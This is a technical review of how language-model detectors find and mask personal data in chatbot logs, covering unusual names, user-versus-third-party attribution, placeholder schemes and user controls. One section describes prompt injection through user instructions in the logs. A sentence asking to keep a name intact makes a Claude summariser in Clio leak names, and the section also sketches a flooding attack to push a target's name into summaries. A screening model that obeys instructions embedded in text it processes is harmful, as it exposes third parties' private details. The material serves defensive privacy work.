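Common names cause little trouble. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) tested unusual ones in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* They used AmBench, a collection of more than 12,000 real names that are each one letter away from the name of a place, company, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. Examples include Canad, Versache and Adomite, which resembles the mineral adamite.

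The researchers collected names from genealogy sites and other public lists, and dropped any that a public database also recorded as something other than a person. GPT-4o wrote two-sentence texts that would make sense about either a person or a thing, and the researchers kept 25 that two human readers both approved. In one, the writer has been reading about Adomite and says "the subject" can be deceptive at first glance. The researchers put each name into five texts, which made about 60,000 tests. For comparison, they also used the 200 most popular American first names of the past century.

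Pham and colleagues prompted twelve language models to find personal details of twenty types in the texts, including names, places, organisations and health information. They report that recall was 20 to 40% lower for the unusual names than for the popular ones. That range gives the five kinds of name equal weight, although the collection has 5,245 syndrome-like names and only 589 mineral-like ones. If every name counts equally, recall was 14 to 37 percentage points lower for eleven of the models. It was no lower for the other, Llama 3.1 8B, but that model missed 13% of the popular names and often listed names that weren't in the text.

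These figures count a name as found only if the model labelled it as a person's. If a model labels Versache as an organisation, that counts as a miss, but a screener who also removes organisations will still remove the name. The last column below gives the share of unusual names that each model did not label at all, calculated from the researchers' breakdown of errors and the number of names of each kind.

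| Model | Popular names found | Unusual names labelled as names | Unusual names not marked at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 86% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 99.1% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 81% | 4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.6% | 80% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.7% | 78% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 69% | 16% |

For a team that deletes everything a detector marks, most of these models did much better than their recall suggests. The names they left unmarked were concentrated in a few kinds. GPT-4o marked nearly all the company-like names, though it labelled a third of them as companies. It left 84% of the mineral-like names unmarked, probably because the twenty types in the prompt did not include minerals.

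Pham and colleagues call the main cause *name regularity bias*, which means that a model goes by the look of a word rather than by how the sentence uses it. They give the example of someone who reports finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site and says the culprit has probably left. OpenAI's GPT and other popular models classed Adomite as a substance, though no such substance exists. The phrase "traces of" usually comes before a substance, many minerals end in "-ite", and the name is one letter away from the mineral adamite. The word "culprit" should have outweighed these cues because it suggests that Adomite is a person.

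Some misses, though, occur because the text doesn't show that a word is a name, as in a remark about reading up on Adomite. The researchers showed 204 volunteers a selection of names that models often got wrong. The volunteers took 66% of these names for people, but only 33% of the mineral-like ones. They also took 40% of the real places, companies and other things for people. Low scores on mineral-like names therefore partly reflect whether a model knows rare surnames. A screener can do without that knowledge by treating an unfamiliar word as a name whenever a person would fit the sentence.

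Pham and colleagues tried prompts of this kind. Telling the model to consider that an odd-looking word might be a name raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 78% to 82% but made no difference to gpt-oss-20B. Adding a worked example raised Gemini 2.5 Flash to 95%, but the example closely resembled the test texts, so the gain on a team's own logs will probably be smaller. Without such prompts, the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash found 92% to 93% of the unusual names and raised no false alarms.

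Usernames cause similar trouble when they read like ordinary phrases. GPT-5-mini found only 37% of a set of real Reddit usernames such as "too-old-for-this", compared with 87% of the usernames of the site's most frequent commenters.

### Why the same people lose out

A detector with an average recall of 86% misses 14% of names on average, but the risk varies from person to person. If it mistakes Albanir, a rare Brazilian first name, for a form of Albania, it will probably do so in many of the conversations that mention that person, because people keep the same name from one conversation to the next. The same detector will almost never miss the name William.

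Rarity explains only part of this. Recall rose with the number of Google results for company-like and bacterium-like names, but recall for mineral-like names rose and then fell among the most common ones. Pham and colleagues used only names in Latin letters and did not sort them by nationality or ethnicity, so their test can't show which groups are most affected. They cite earlier research that found demographic bias in many older name recognisers. The people affected have little chance of noticing, especially third parties who don't know the conversation exists.

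A detector may recognise a name in one place and miss it in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled at least 10% of the names in each unusual category differently from one text to another. One missed mention can reveal a name that has been removed everywhere else. Software can catch many of these misses by searching the whole conversation for every name the detector has found.

### When the user's instructions reach the screener

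Chat logs are full of instructions to the chatbot, and a language model that screens the logs can mistake them for instructions to itself. Maria's "Keep sentences short" would do little harm, but if she had written "Don't change Daniel's name", a screening model might have left the name in. Pham and colleagues call this *benign prompt injection*. The user is only talking to the chatbot, whereas in an ordinary prompt injection an attacker plants commands in a text for a model to obey.

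They tested the effect on Anthropic's Clio, which has a Claude model summarise each conversation and tells it to leave out names and other proper nouns. They ran simulated chats through Clio's published prompts, using Claude 3.5 Haiku for the summaries. In each chat, the user asked the chatbot to paraphrase an AmBench text. In a second version, the user also told the chatbot to keep the name intact, "even if it looks like a typo". The table shows how often the name appeared in the summary.

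| Kind of name | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Place-like | 7.2% | 29.8% |
| Company-like | 0% | 0.8% |
| Syndrome-like | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| Mineral-like | 11.3% | 35.4% |
| Bacterium-like | 1.0% | 24.9% |
| Popular first names | 7.6% | 7.6% |

Adding the one-sentence instruction more than quadrupled leaks of unusual names. The average leak rate across the five unusual kinds rose from 3.9% to 18.2%. Counting every name equally, the rise was from about 1.8% to 8.4%, because company-like and syndrome-like names, which hardly leaked, make up nearly three quarters of the collection. The instruction had no effect on popular names, whose leaks mostly involved names that are also places, such as Austin and Virginia. It seems to increase leaks mainly when the model is already uncertain whether the word is a name.

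Clio also has a Claude model grade text for privacy from 1 (identifiable) to 5, and discards anything below 3. When the instruction caused a leak, summaries with a popular name averaged 1.36, which Clio would reject, while those with a mineral-like name averaged 3.35, which would pass.

The figures overstate how often such names would reach an analyst. The real system groups similar conversations, drops small groups and grades only the descriptions of the groups, so a name from a single summary would usually be lost before an analyst saw the results. Pham and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that someone with access to Clio's output could get a target's unusual name into a group's description by starting many chats that contain it. The Claude models in the test are also well behind the current ones.

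A team can reduce the risk by having the model only list the passages to remove and letting ordinary software remove them. The user's instruction might still keep a name off the list, but the model no longer writes the text that people will read. A tool that has to write summaries can reject any summary that repeats an unusual capitalised word from the user's message.

### The user's name and everyone else's

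Chen and colleagues decide whose name appears in a message by comparing it with the account holder's. Their prompt gives the detector the message and the user's verified full name. The detector treats a name as the user's if it matches the verified name or is a recognisable variant, such as one with or without a title or middle name, or a different transliteration. It treats every other name as a third party's.

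Only the user's own full name gets the type Real Name. The prompt also lists at PL2 the names, contact details and relationships of relatives, friends and emergency contacts, and these fit the type Relationship Info. In Maria's message, "Maria Ortega" is therefore a Real Name and "Daniel" is Relationship Info.

Comparing names works better than looking for phrases such as "my name is". If Maria pastes in a letter that begins "My name is Daniel Ortega", a detector that relied on the phrase would mistake Daniel for the user, but comparing the names avoids this error. The type matters later because the MemPrivacy system uses it to build the label that replaces the name. If the system labelled Maria's own name as her brother's, the assistant would mistake her for him.

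The rule is less clear about people who are neither family nor friends, such as colleagues, landlords, doctors, clients or former partners, because the prompt doesn't mention them. The general definition of PL2 covers anything that can identify a specific person, which includes a landlord's full name, but a strict reader could leave the name unmarked because landlords aren't on the list. Marking it is safer and fits the purpose of the standard better. The detector still has to choose a type. Real Name doesn't apply, and Relationship Info is an odd label for somebody the user has met once. The prompt lets the model supply its own type, so the same landlord might get different types in different messages. A team could avoid this by adding a type such as "Other Person's Name".

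First names on their own are also unclear. If Maria writes "it's Maria again", most readers would take the name as hers, but the variants Chen and colleagues mention don't include a name with the surname dropped.

In other situations, the rule gives a wrong answer or none:

| Situation | Example | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname | Maria signs an email "Mimi" | Probably a third party |
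| Former name | A reference letter uses Maria's surname before marriage | Probably a third party |
| Namesake | Maria asks about her grandmother, also called Maria Ortega | The user |
| Shared account | Her husband types "I'm Luis and I have gout" | Luis is a third party, although he is the one typing |
| Pasted letter with no name | "I was diagnosed in March", written by Daniel | No name to compare, so the diagnosis looks like Maria's |
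| No account name | A service like WildChat's, which anyone could use without an account | Nothing to compare with |

In the first four cases, the name is still likely to get PL2 protection, but it is attributed to the wrong person. That error matters little for a team that deletes both kinds of name, but it matters a lot for an assistant that stores notes about the user. The pasted letter is the worst case for a memory system because no name beside the sensitive fact shows that it isn't about Maria.

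The comparison also requires the user's real name. The MemPrivacy model runs on the user's own device, where supplying the name adds little risk. A researcher who wanted to apply the rule to a log without account names would first have to obtain them, which would add a direct identifier to data that had none. For such a log, it is better to look for places where users introduce themselves or sign a message outside pasted text, and to accept that some names will have no clear owner.

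### Facts need owners too

Knowing who a name refers to doesn't always show whose health information a message contains. Suppose Maria asks the chatbot to rewrite an email to her brother Daniel: "his biopsy was positive". Most readers will assume she is describing what the email should convey, so the biopsy is Daniel's. But if the words after the colon are the email itself, "his" must mean another man, perhaps their father, because Maria would write "your biopsy" to Daniel. A detector can protect the result without resolving this, since it belongs to a third party on both readings, but an assistant that saved "Daniel has cancer" would be guessing.

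Some systems try to avoid the problem by restricting what they extract. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, prepared chat data with a prompt that tells a language model to focus exclusively on "User A" and to quote personal data only from what that person typed. This filters text by who wrote it, so it can still extract information about other people. Applied to Maria's message, it would pick out Daniel's biopsy as health data, and the output has no field for the person concerned. Anyone who read the list as facts about Maria would wrongly attribute the biopsy to her. The filter does serve its narrower purpose of keeping the chatbot's words out of the results.

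Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, instead filter disclosures by whom they are about. They built one extractor for disclosures about the user and another for disclosures about anyone. They ran the user-only extractor on the opening turns of 40,000 conversations from WildChat and a similar collection, because those logs contain so much fiction. After they also removed non-English and sexual messages by hand, 166 turns remained. They ran the broader extractor on rewritten versions of messages already known to contain user disclosures, where the risk of picking up fiction was lower.

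Even the stricter search let through a doubtful case. One published example is a question about a business name for a 13-year-old girl who makes dance videos, with her age and gender marked as the user's own. The girl or a parent may have typed it. Under the MemPrivacy standard, her details are PL3 whoever typed them, because she is under 14.

The looser prompt covers anyone named or described by role, including someone the user is writing on behalf of, as in a request for a short biography of a 35-year-old nurse in Boston. But it excludes "purely incidental third parties", such as celebrities or a researcher the user is contacting. A researcher can be a private person, and an email to one may contain their address and details of a dispute. The exception suits the prompt's original use, which was estimating how many people match a description, but teams that borrow the prompt to clean logs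 should remove it.

### Famous people and invented ones

A detector that marked every name would return many presidents, philosophers and detectives. MemPrivacy exempts famous people only if they are known nationally or worldwide and the message doesn't link them to the user's life. A question about a president's speech needs no mark, but "My uncle drives the president, and they leave at seven" does, because it connects the president to the user's family and reveals a routine.

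This exemption doesn't cover a town councillor or a head teacher, whose names may be easy to look up but who are not known nationally. Clio's grading prompt, by contrast, rates a summary about questions on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris as fully private, and does the same for one about the Zebb Quinn case, a well-known missing-person investigation, although the public knows Quinn only because he disappeared. Exempting him may be harmless in a summary that only repeats the news, but it would be wrong for a message from a relative with details that never became public.

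Fame also doesn't make every fact about a person public. If a hospital worker types in a minister's test results, the results are not general knowledge even though the minister's name is. A sensible reading of the exemption is that it covers only the name and widely known facts, and that the ordinary levels apply to anything else about the person. A detector should also compare a name with the user's before checking whether the name is famous, because the user may share a name with a film star.

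The MemPrivacy prompt has no rule for fictional characters. Read literally, it treats a story character as a third party, because the character's name doesn't match the user's. The WildChat stories showed that invented characters can be hard to tell from people the user knows, but the request offers some clues. "Write a story about a detective called Daniel" suggests an invented person. A request for a story about a Daniel who works at the user's office, with a full name and a real street, suggests a colleague, and an erotic story about him would be among the most harmful things in the log.

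Zhang and colleagues tested a single classifier on one company's share of their tutoring transcripts with confusable names. It found 97% of the private details, but only 41% of what it marked was private. When the largest reviewing model then checked each candidate, precision rose to 90% and recall fell to 89%. This preserved far more lesson content but also left in more of the students' names. The transcripts record who is a student and who is a tutor, which helps the reviewer, but chatbot logs lack this information.

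Mistaking a fictional name for a real one usually does less harm than the reverse. Replacing a fictional detective's name with a label does little harm if the team can restore it, while leaving a colleague's name in an erotic story can do serious damage. But when a team is counting disclosures, every invented character mistaken for a real person inflates the total.

### What the tests measure

Chen and colleagues give no separate score for telling the user's name from other people's, so a model could confuse every user with their relatives and still get a high F1 score. Their F1 score averages the scores for each passage's text, level and type, and the type score depends on how similar in meaning the model's label is to the correct one. For example, a model might mark "Daniel" correctly at PL2 but label it Real Name instead of Relationship Info. If those two labels have a similarity of 0.5,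 the item scores (1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or 0.83.

The data for a direct test already exist. The annotators could consult the invented user's profile when they checked each type, so a team could count how often a model labels the user's name as a third party's, and the reverse. But the result would come mostly from generated conversations, where the account name is always present and correct.

Zhang and colleagues test whether a detector can tell if a name belongs to a real person in the session, but not which person it belongs to. Students' and tutors' names both count as private, so a detector that confused the two would score the same.

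Dash and colleagues took 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about people who donated their chat histories, and asked GPT-4o whether each note followed from what the user had typed. Given the user's full history, the model rated 77% of the notes as directly stated or fairly paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and the rest as weakly supported or unsupported. Two of the researchers rated 50 notes themselves and agreed with the model about 94% of the time.

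A note that wrongly said Maria had her brother's illness should score badly on this test, but so would a note with a wrong date, and the researchers don't report errors about people separately. Their examples show how ChatGPT could attach a fact to the wrong person. One user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name, which wasn't in the typed message and probably came from the user's own CV. If someone uploaded a friend's CV to help with an application, the same step would save the friend's name as the user's. Another user asked for a more interesting job for somebody who had been a travel writer, probably a fictional character, and ChatGPT saved a note that this person was now a creative director.

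### Do third parties need more protection?

Maria, not Daniel, chose to tell a chatbot about his cancer. She can delete the conversation or opt out of training, but Daniel has no account and probably doesn't know that the conversation exists. European law treats them the same, since both are identifiable people. Some people would protect Daniel more strictly, because Maria can weigh the risk against the help she gets, while he bears the risk without getting any help.

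The main objection is that users have good reasons to talk about other people. Maria can't get help with the email if the chatbot never learns that it is about a biopsy. A man who looks after his mother may want the chatbot to remember her medicines. Information about a third party can also be about the user, since a brother's cancer may be relevant to Maria's own health.

Chen and colleagues tested how hiding personal information affects assistants with memory. Permanently replacing protected passages with asterisks greatly reduced accuracy, while labels that showed the type of information barely affected it. Numbered labels with no type fell in between, reducing accuracy by about 3 to 9 percentage points. An assistant can apparently do without Daniel's name if the label still shows that he is a relative. These figures cover all protected passages, including the user's own, so they don't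 show how protecting only third parties would affect accuracy.

A team can resolve much of the conflict by separating the live conversation from the copies it keeps. The chatbot needs Daniel's diagnosis to write the email, but review, research and training rarely require it. Memory is harder because it stores information for later use. It is reasonable to save a third party's health or money matters in memory only when the user asks, and to save the smallest useful fact. "Keep the tone gentle in emails to Daniel" would serve Maria well without recording his illness.

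Stricter rules for third parties also depend on telling them apart from the user, and there is less evidence on this than on any other part of the task. If a detector mistook Daniel for the user, he would get the weaker protection. For stored copies, the safer default is to protect everyone equally at the level the information calls for, since that works even when the detector gets the owner wrong. Attribution can then be used where it is needed, such as for assistant memory, counts of what users disclose about themselves, and requests from people who want to see their data.

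### A procedure for deciding

These steps combine the rules above and fill the gaps in them:

1. Ask whether the word could be a person's name. If a person would fit the sentence, treat it as a name, however odd it looks.
2. Compare it with the account name, if the log has one. If it matches, check for signs of a namesake. Without an account name, look for the user introducing themselves outside pasted text.
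3. If the name isn't the user's, ask whether it belongs to a nationally or internationally known person and whether the message sticks to public facts with no link to the user's life. If so, leave it.
4. Ask whether the person is invented. Leave the name only if the request is plainly for fiction or an exercise and nothing ties the character to a real person.
5. Treat everybody else as a private third party, whether relative, colleague, landlord or stranger.
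6. Give each sensitive fact an owner. If the owner is unclear, record that, protect the fact anyway and keep it out of any notes about the user.

| Name | Decision | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| "Maria Ortega" | The user, PL2: she introduces herself and the account name matches | A different account name, which could mean a shared account |
| "Daniel" | A private third party, PL2: Maria calls him her brother. The biopsy and chemotherapy are PL3 and most likely his | A request for a story in which Daniel is plainly made up |
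| A head of state, in a question about a speech | Leave unmarked | A link to the user's life, or a private fact such as an unpublished diagnosis |
| A detective in a story the user asks for | Leave unmarked | A real person's full name, workplace or street |

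## Acting on what is found: masking, placeholders, storage rules and warnings

After a detector marks and grades a passage, a team decides how to handle it based on the grade and on what each copy of the text is for.

### Default rules for each level

Chen and colleagues give default handling rules for each MemPrivacy level.

| Level | Long-term memory | Other storage | What the assistant should do |
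|---|---|---|---|
| PL1 | Allowed, if the user can delete it | Summaries of preferences, not the user's own words | Personalise replies, without treating guesses about the user as facts |
| PL2 | Not by default | Only if the service needs it, with encryption, access control and an audit trail | Avoid repeating it; ask the user to confirm where it has to appear |
| PL3 | No | Only with a compelling need and a clear legal basis, with encryption of each field | Mask the key parts and warn the user |
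| PL4 | Never | None, including databases and logs | Remove or block it at once and advise the user to replace the credential |

They add rules for particular kinds of information. A service that checks identity documents should keep the result of the check, not the document number. An assistant should reduce location data to a city or region and use pasted emails only for the current request, so Maria's assistant should keep nothing of the email to Daniel after rewriting it. By default, the assistant should keep no long-term record of a user's stress or emotions, although remarks about them are only PL1.

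When a password, login code or key appears, the assistant should immediately tell the user to replace it. This rule makes no exception for secrets caught early, but where they are caught matters. If a filter on Maria's phone removes "demo-4471" before the message is sent, the provider never receives the key, and telling her so is probably enough. If a detector on the server finds it, the key has already left her phone and may be in several logs, so she should replace it. Only Maria knows whether it is a test key, so the warning can tell her to replace it if it gives access to a real system.

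The ban on storing PL4 items fits credentials better than company secrets, because a company has to keep its own roadmap somewhere. Chen and colleagues' more detailed rules allow a restricted internal store for such material. None of these storage rules has experimental support yet, because the researchers tested only ways of replacing text.

### Ways to treat a marked passage

Here are the main treatments, applied to "my brother Daniel: his biopsy was positive".

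| Treatment | Text that remains | Can the user get the original back? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | my brother: his | No |
| Cover it with a symbol | my brother ■■■: his ■■■ | No |
| Replace it with a numbered blank | my brother MASK_1: his MASK_2 | Yes, from a stored table |
| Replace it with a typed placeholder | my brother RELATIONSHIP_INFO_1: his MEDICAL_HEALTH_1 | Yes, from a stored table |
| Make it more general | my brother: a medical test brought bad news | No |
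| Swap in a realistic stand-in | my brother Peter: his biopsy was positive | Yes, from a stored table or with a secret key |

Deleting sensitive text can mislead later readers, who can't tell that anything is missing. Replacing it with a symbol marks the gap but makes all gaps look alike, so readers can't tell two men in the same email apart. Numbered placeholders distinguish them, and adding a type label also shows what kind of information was removed. Replacing the text with more general wording keeps some of the meaning, which suits text that people will study later, but nobody can recover the exact words from it.

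Stand-ins keep sentences natural. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) compared them with typed placeholders on 1,123 queries. Stand-ins scored 94.9% for similarity in meaning, and placeholders scored 81.6%. In the placeholder method as Jathanna describes it, the labels stay in the reply, so a letter comes back addressed to "[PERSON]". A system that puts the original values back would avoid this.

Fake values can replace names and numbers but not most health facts, because an email written from a false diagnosis would be wrong. A request for nearby restaurants is useless if the address is replaced with one in another city, so Jathanna's system changes the house number by two to eight instead, unless the message involves a sensitive topic such as abortion or domestic violence.

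Dates need similar care. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) tested ways of disguising dates in 97 documents with two dates each. When the system scrambled each date separately, the chatbot got the order of events right in only 54% of documents. Moving all the dates by the same number of days raised this to 100%, but the chatbot then correctly judged whether events were past or future in only 5%. Moving the stated current date as well raised the latter figure to 77%, about the same as with the real dates (73%).

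A program that invents stand-ins for personal details can also reuse the same ones for different people. In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, Sadani and Kumar (2026) gave a small language model three worked examples and asked it to make up names, addresses and dates. The model copied the values in the examples whatever the input was, which could merge many people in a log into one invented person. Changing the examples from one input to the next fixed the problem.

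In a log that people will read later, typed placeholders have the advantage of being obviously artificial. A reader who sees "Peter" can't tell whether it is a substitute or a real name that the detector missed.

### The placeholder method, step by step

Suppose Maria sends her message from a phone that runs the MemPrivacy system:

1. The detector returns each private passage with its level and type.
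2. The software compares each level with a threshold that Maria can set. At PL2, it replaces all five private passages. At PL3, it leaves both names and replaces the two health facts and the key. At PL4, it replaces only the key.
3. For each passage it has to replace, the software looks in a table on the phone. If the passage is already there, it reuses the old placeholder. If not, it creates one from the type and the next free number, and saves the pair.
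4. It puts the placeholders into the message and sends that version to the server.
5. The server writes its reply and its notes about Maria using only the placeholders.
6. The phone looks up each placeholder in the reply and puts the original text back.

With the threshold at PL2 and an empty table, the phone would store something like this:

| Placeholder | Original text | Level |
|---|---|---|
| REAL_NAME_1 | Maria Ortega | PL2 |
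| RELATIONSHIP_INFO_1 | Daniel | PL2 |
| MEDICAL_HEALTH_1 | biopsy was positive | PL3 |
| MEDICAL_HEALTH_2 | starts chemotherapy on Monday | PL3 |
| KEY_1 | demo-4471 | PL4 |

The server would receive: "I'm REAL_NAME_1. Rewrite this email to my brother RELATIONSHIP_INFO_1: his MEDICAL_HEALTH_1 and he MEDICAL_HEALTH_2. Also, my script fails; the key is KEY_1. Keep sentences short."

Maria gets poor help with the email. The placeholder shows that the news is medical but not that it is bad, so the server can't choose a fitting tone. Restoring the original text may also break the grammar. If the reply contains "you MEDICAL_HEALTH_2", Maria will read "you starts chemotherapy on Monday". Placeholders work best for names, numbers and other values that fit unchanged into a new sentence.

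The threshold can also be PL1, but the detector never marks PL1 items, so that setting has the same effect as PL2.

Reusing placeholders makes long-term memory possible. If Maria writes next month that Daniel has finished his treatment, the server receives RELATIONSHIP_INFO_1 again and can connect the news with its earlier notes. A simple text match would give her brother a second placeholder if she wrote "Danny" instead, and would give a colleague also called Daniel the same placeholder as her brother. Chen and colleagues don't specify what happens in either case.

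A stable placeholder also lets the provider build up a history of the person behind RELATIONSHIP_INFO_1, even without knowing who he is. Elmahallawy and colleagues prevent this by changing the replacement names every session, so that Daniel might be Peter in one session and Louis in the next. Their system also erases its table of names when the session ends. An assistant with long-term memory couldn't use this method as it stands, because it couldn't connect the two names or turn old ones back into Daniel.

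The table on the phone needs its own protection because it collects Maria's most sensitive details in one place. Jathanna's system encrypts a separate table for each conversation. The MemPrivacy algorithm saves every value it replaces, including PL4 items, which conflicts with the rule that no database may hold PL4 items. A simple fix is to give a credential a placeholder without saving the value. The reply would then show KEY_1, and Maria could paste the key in herself.

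A chatbot's server typically receives the whole conversation again with each new message, so software that cleans only the latest message would send the earlier ones unprotected. Jathanna's system keeps two histories, one with real values for the screen and one with placeholders for the server. Businesses that pass customer data to a language model can also replace it just before sending the request. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) points out that the provider, the application's logs and its debugging records then all receive the same placeholder text.

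### What replacement costs an assistant with memory

In the memory tests by Chen and colleagues, asterisks reduced accuracy far more than labels did. Chen and colleagues also report results for each memory system. GPT-4.1 managed the notes and wrote the answers, and GPT-5.2 graded the answers. Mem0, the main case here, extracts short facts from conversations and searches them when a question comes in. The table shows the share of correct answers about the generated conversations, with PL2, PL3 and PL4 items replaced. The MemPrivacy model marked the passages to replace, except where the table names another detector.

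| Treatment | Mem0 | LangMem | Memobase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 68.6% | 65.4% | 38.6% |
| Asterisks | 26.8% | 38.7% | 21.6% |
| Numbered blanks | 63.9% | 58.7% | 33.9% |
| Typed placeholders | 67.9% | 64.1% | 37.9% |
| Typed placeholders, GPT-5.2 as detector | 32.2% | 54.0% | 33.6% |
| Typed placeholders, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think as detector | 37.6% | 58.1% | 25.5% |

Replacing private details with asterisks lowered Mem0's accuracy by 42 percentage points, partly because many of the test questions ask for those details. If asterisks have replaced a phone number, no memory system can correctly answer a question that asks for it. The loss would be smaller for an assistant that mostly remembers tastes and habits. On the PersonaMem-v2 conversations, which contain far fewer private details, asterisks lowered Mem0's accuracy by 11 points, from 55.4% to 44.1%.

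Numbered blanks did much better because the software could restore the value whenever Mem0 found the right blank. A note such as "phone number is MASK_17" has enough words around the blank for a search to find it. Adding the type of information to the blank raised accuracy by another four points, or about 25 questions. The choice of levels barely changed accuracy, so the test gives little reason to leave names and health facts exposed.

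With GPT-5.2 as the detector, Mem0's accuracy fell to 32.2%, not far above the result for asterisks, even though the placeholders had the same form. This result is much harder to explain. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method depends critically on accurate detection. GPT-5.2 was less accurate than their own model, with 65% precision and 78% recall, compared with about 87% on both measures.

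But those errors don't obviously lead to wrong answers. A private detail that the detector misses stays readable, which should make questions about it easier to answer. If the detector marks something harmless, the phone can still restore it. Numbered blanks carry even less information than badly chosen types, and they lower Mem0's score by only five points.

GPT-5.2 may have marked longer passages than it should have. If one placeholder replaces a whole sentence, Mem0 has few words left to match with a question. GPT-5.2 may also have marked the same person inconsistently. If it marks "Daniel" in one message and "my brother Daniel" in the next, the table gives him two placeholders, and Mem0 cannot link them. Because Mem0 also keeps old facts alongside new ones, separate notes about him could accumulate under each placeholder.

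The other columns suggest that detection isn't the whole explanation. With GPT-5.2 as the detector, LangMem lost 11 points and Memobase only five. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think detected private details better than GPT-5.2 but led to worse results on Memobase. The cause may therefore be how Mem0 handles certain placeholders, or a fault in the test, such as placeholders that the software failed to restore.

Chen and colleagues don't break down the wrong answers, and they report a single figure for each setting without showing how much it varies between runs. Tracing each failed question to the step where the value was lost could narrow down the cause. The value may never have reached Mem0's notes, the search may have missed it, or the software may not have restored it. Until someone does this, a team that uses another detector shouldn't assume that typed placeholders will lower its score by only one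 point.

### Getting the values back in a reply

Software can restore the original details only if the chatbot repeats the placeholders in a recognisable form. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested this with invented contracts, letters and medical summaries, which two language models summarised and answered. The software restored at least 99% of placeholders in UK English but only 94.6% of name placeholders in Russian. Russian surnames change their endings with their role in the sentence, and the software often produced the wrong form. Beskorovainyi built both the software and the test, but published the rules and documents for the last rounds before running those rounds.

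Elmahallawy and colleagues restored the original value for every stand-in that appeared in a reply, but three small models included only 42% to 80% of the stand-ins in their replies. Some of the missing ones probably weren't needed, and others may have been lost in paraphrase.

How placeholders affect the quality of replies depends on the task. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a small model answered 50 prompts containing personal information, each with and without placeholders. A language model acting as judge preferred the answer to the original prompt in 78% of cases. That seems a substantial loss, although the paper calls it modest. In *RAGAL* (2026), typed placeholders improved a government agency's support assistant. The assistant drew on past support tickets and had been copying one client's real values into answers for another. After the developers replaced these values with placeholders,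 it wrote reusable templates instead.

### Asking the user

Software can't determine whether Maria minds the provider seeing her name, or whether the email needs Daniel's name. It can instead show her the marked passages before she sends the message and let her choose.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* tested a panel that stopped messages containing certain personal details. Ten computer science students did office-style tasks in a copy of ChatGPT, first without the panel and then, in a later session, with it. The panel detected names, email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses, social security numbers and birth dates. It offered to replace each detail with a label or a fake value or, for addresses and birth dates, to make it more general. The researchers deliberately left out health and financial details to see whether people would protect those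 themselves.

Of the nine students who tried to send flagged details, three replaced everything the panel flagged, five replaced some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. They tended to keep whatever they thought the chatbot needed, and replaced social security numbers most readily. Some stopped using fake names because the panel gave everyone the same one, so people in an email couldn't be told apart. One student took more care with their own details than with other people's, and admitted that this was "not good". For someone in Daniel's position, that is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to the user.

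Students protected few details that the panel hadn't flagged. Only one looked for unflagged details and removed them. Four others noticed some, including a bank account number and an insurance number, or realised that some might remain, but did nothing. The panel included a note that its list might be incomplete. In Maria's case, this panel would flag the two names but not the biopsy, the chemotherapy or the key, and she might well assume the rest of the message is safe.

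The panel did make people aware of other controls. Five students used it to opt out of model training or switch off the chatbot's memory, which nobody had done in the first session. One student then stopped replacing details, trusting the company's promise not to train on them. Opting out of training doesn't stop a provider from storing a conversation or letting staff read it. The study was small. Students also always used the panel in the second session, so practice may explain some of the change.

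*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) tested user controls on a larger scale, with 188 people in the United States. A chatbot interviewed them about using AI in job interviews. Afterwards, one group submitted the transcript unchanged, a second could edit it freely, and a third could edit it with help from a language model that underlined personal details and suggested replacing each with a label or vaguer wording.

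Personal information fell by 41.2% in the group with suggestions but rose by 2.6% in the free-editing group. Many people in the free-editing group fixed typos or expanded their answers, and only 19% of their edits removed personal information, compared with 95% in the group with suggestions. Yet both groups gave similar ratings, around 4 out of 5, for how in control of their privacy they felt, so an edit box alone can make people feel in control without reducing the personal information they share.

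The quarter of participants who had disclosed the most personal details removed 36% of them on average, while the quarter who had disclosed the fewest removed 62%. The researchers found no significant difference in the relevance, clarity or detail of the answers, though with about 60 people in each group they could have missed a small one.

These edits also came after the interview, when the company running the language model had already received the original answers, so they limited only what the researchers saw. A control meant to keep information from that company has to act before the message leaves the device.

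Together, the two studies support automatic protection for credentials and a one-click suggestion for everything else. Users could also set standing preferences, such as always hiding social security numbers. The warning should name the kinds of detail the detector doesn't look for, since a general note had little effect.

### Sending only what the task needs

Another approach is to rewrite the request so that it contains only what the chatbot needs. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a peanut allergy, which matters in a request for hiking snacks but not in one for help with a Python script. A detector that classifies information by type would treat the allergy the same way in both.

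In Huang and colleagues' system, a small model on the user's device rewrites the request, a stronger remote model answers the rewritten version, and another local model combines that answer with the original request. They trained the rewriter, which has three billion parameters, on requests labeled with the details the task needed and the sensitive details it didn't. A rewrite scored −1 if any of those sensitive details survived. Otherwise, its score rose with the share of needed details it kept and fell if it was longer than a reference version. A rewrite twice the reference length kept 37% of its score.

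On general requests, 8% of the rewrites still contained at least one unneeded sensitive detail, compared with 90% of requests after Presidio removed the details it recognised. However, the rewrites kept only 60% of the needed details. On medical exam questions with extra personal details mixed in, Presidio leaked less often (1.8% against 4.2% with rewriting), but the answers obtained with it were less accurate than those from the rewriting system with the best local model, which got 66.7% right. That local model scored 60.7% on its own, and the remote model scored 79.5% when given the full question.

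The 8% figure also makes the rewriter look better than it is, because Huang and colleagues trained it against much the same test that produced the figure. When they asked GPT-4o-mini to look for a wider range of leaks, including combinations of clues that could identify someone, it found at least one in 68% of the rewrites, compared with 86% for Presidio.

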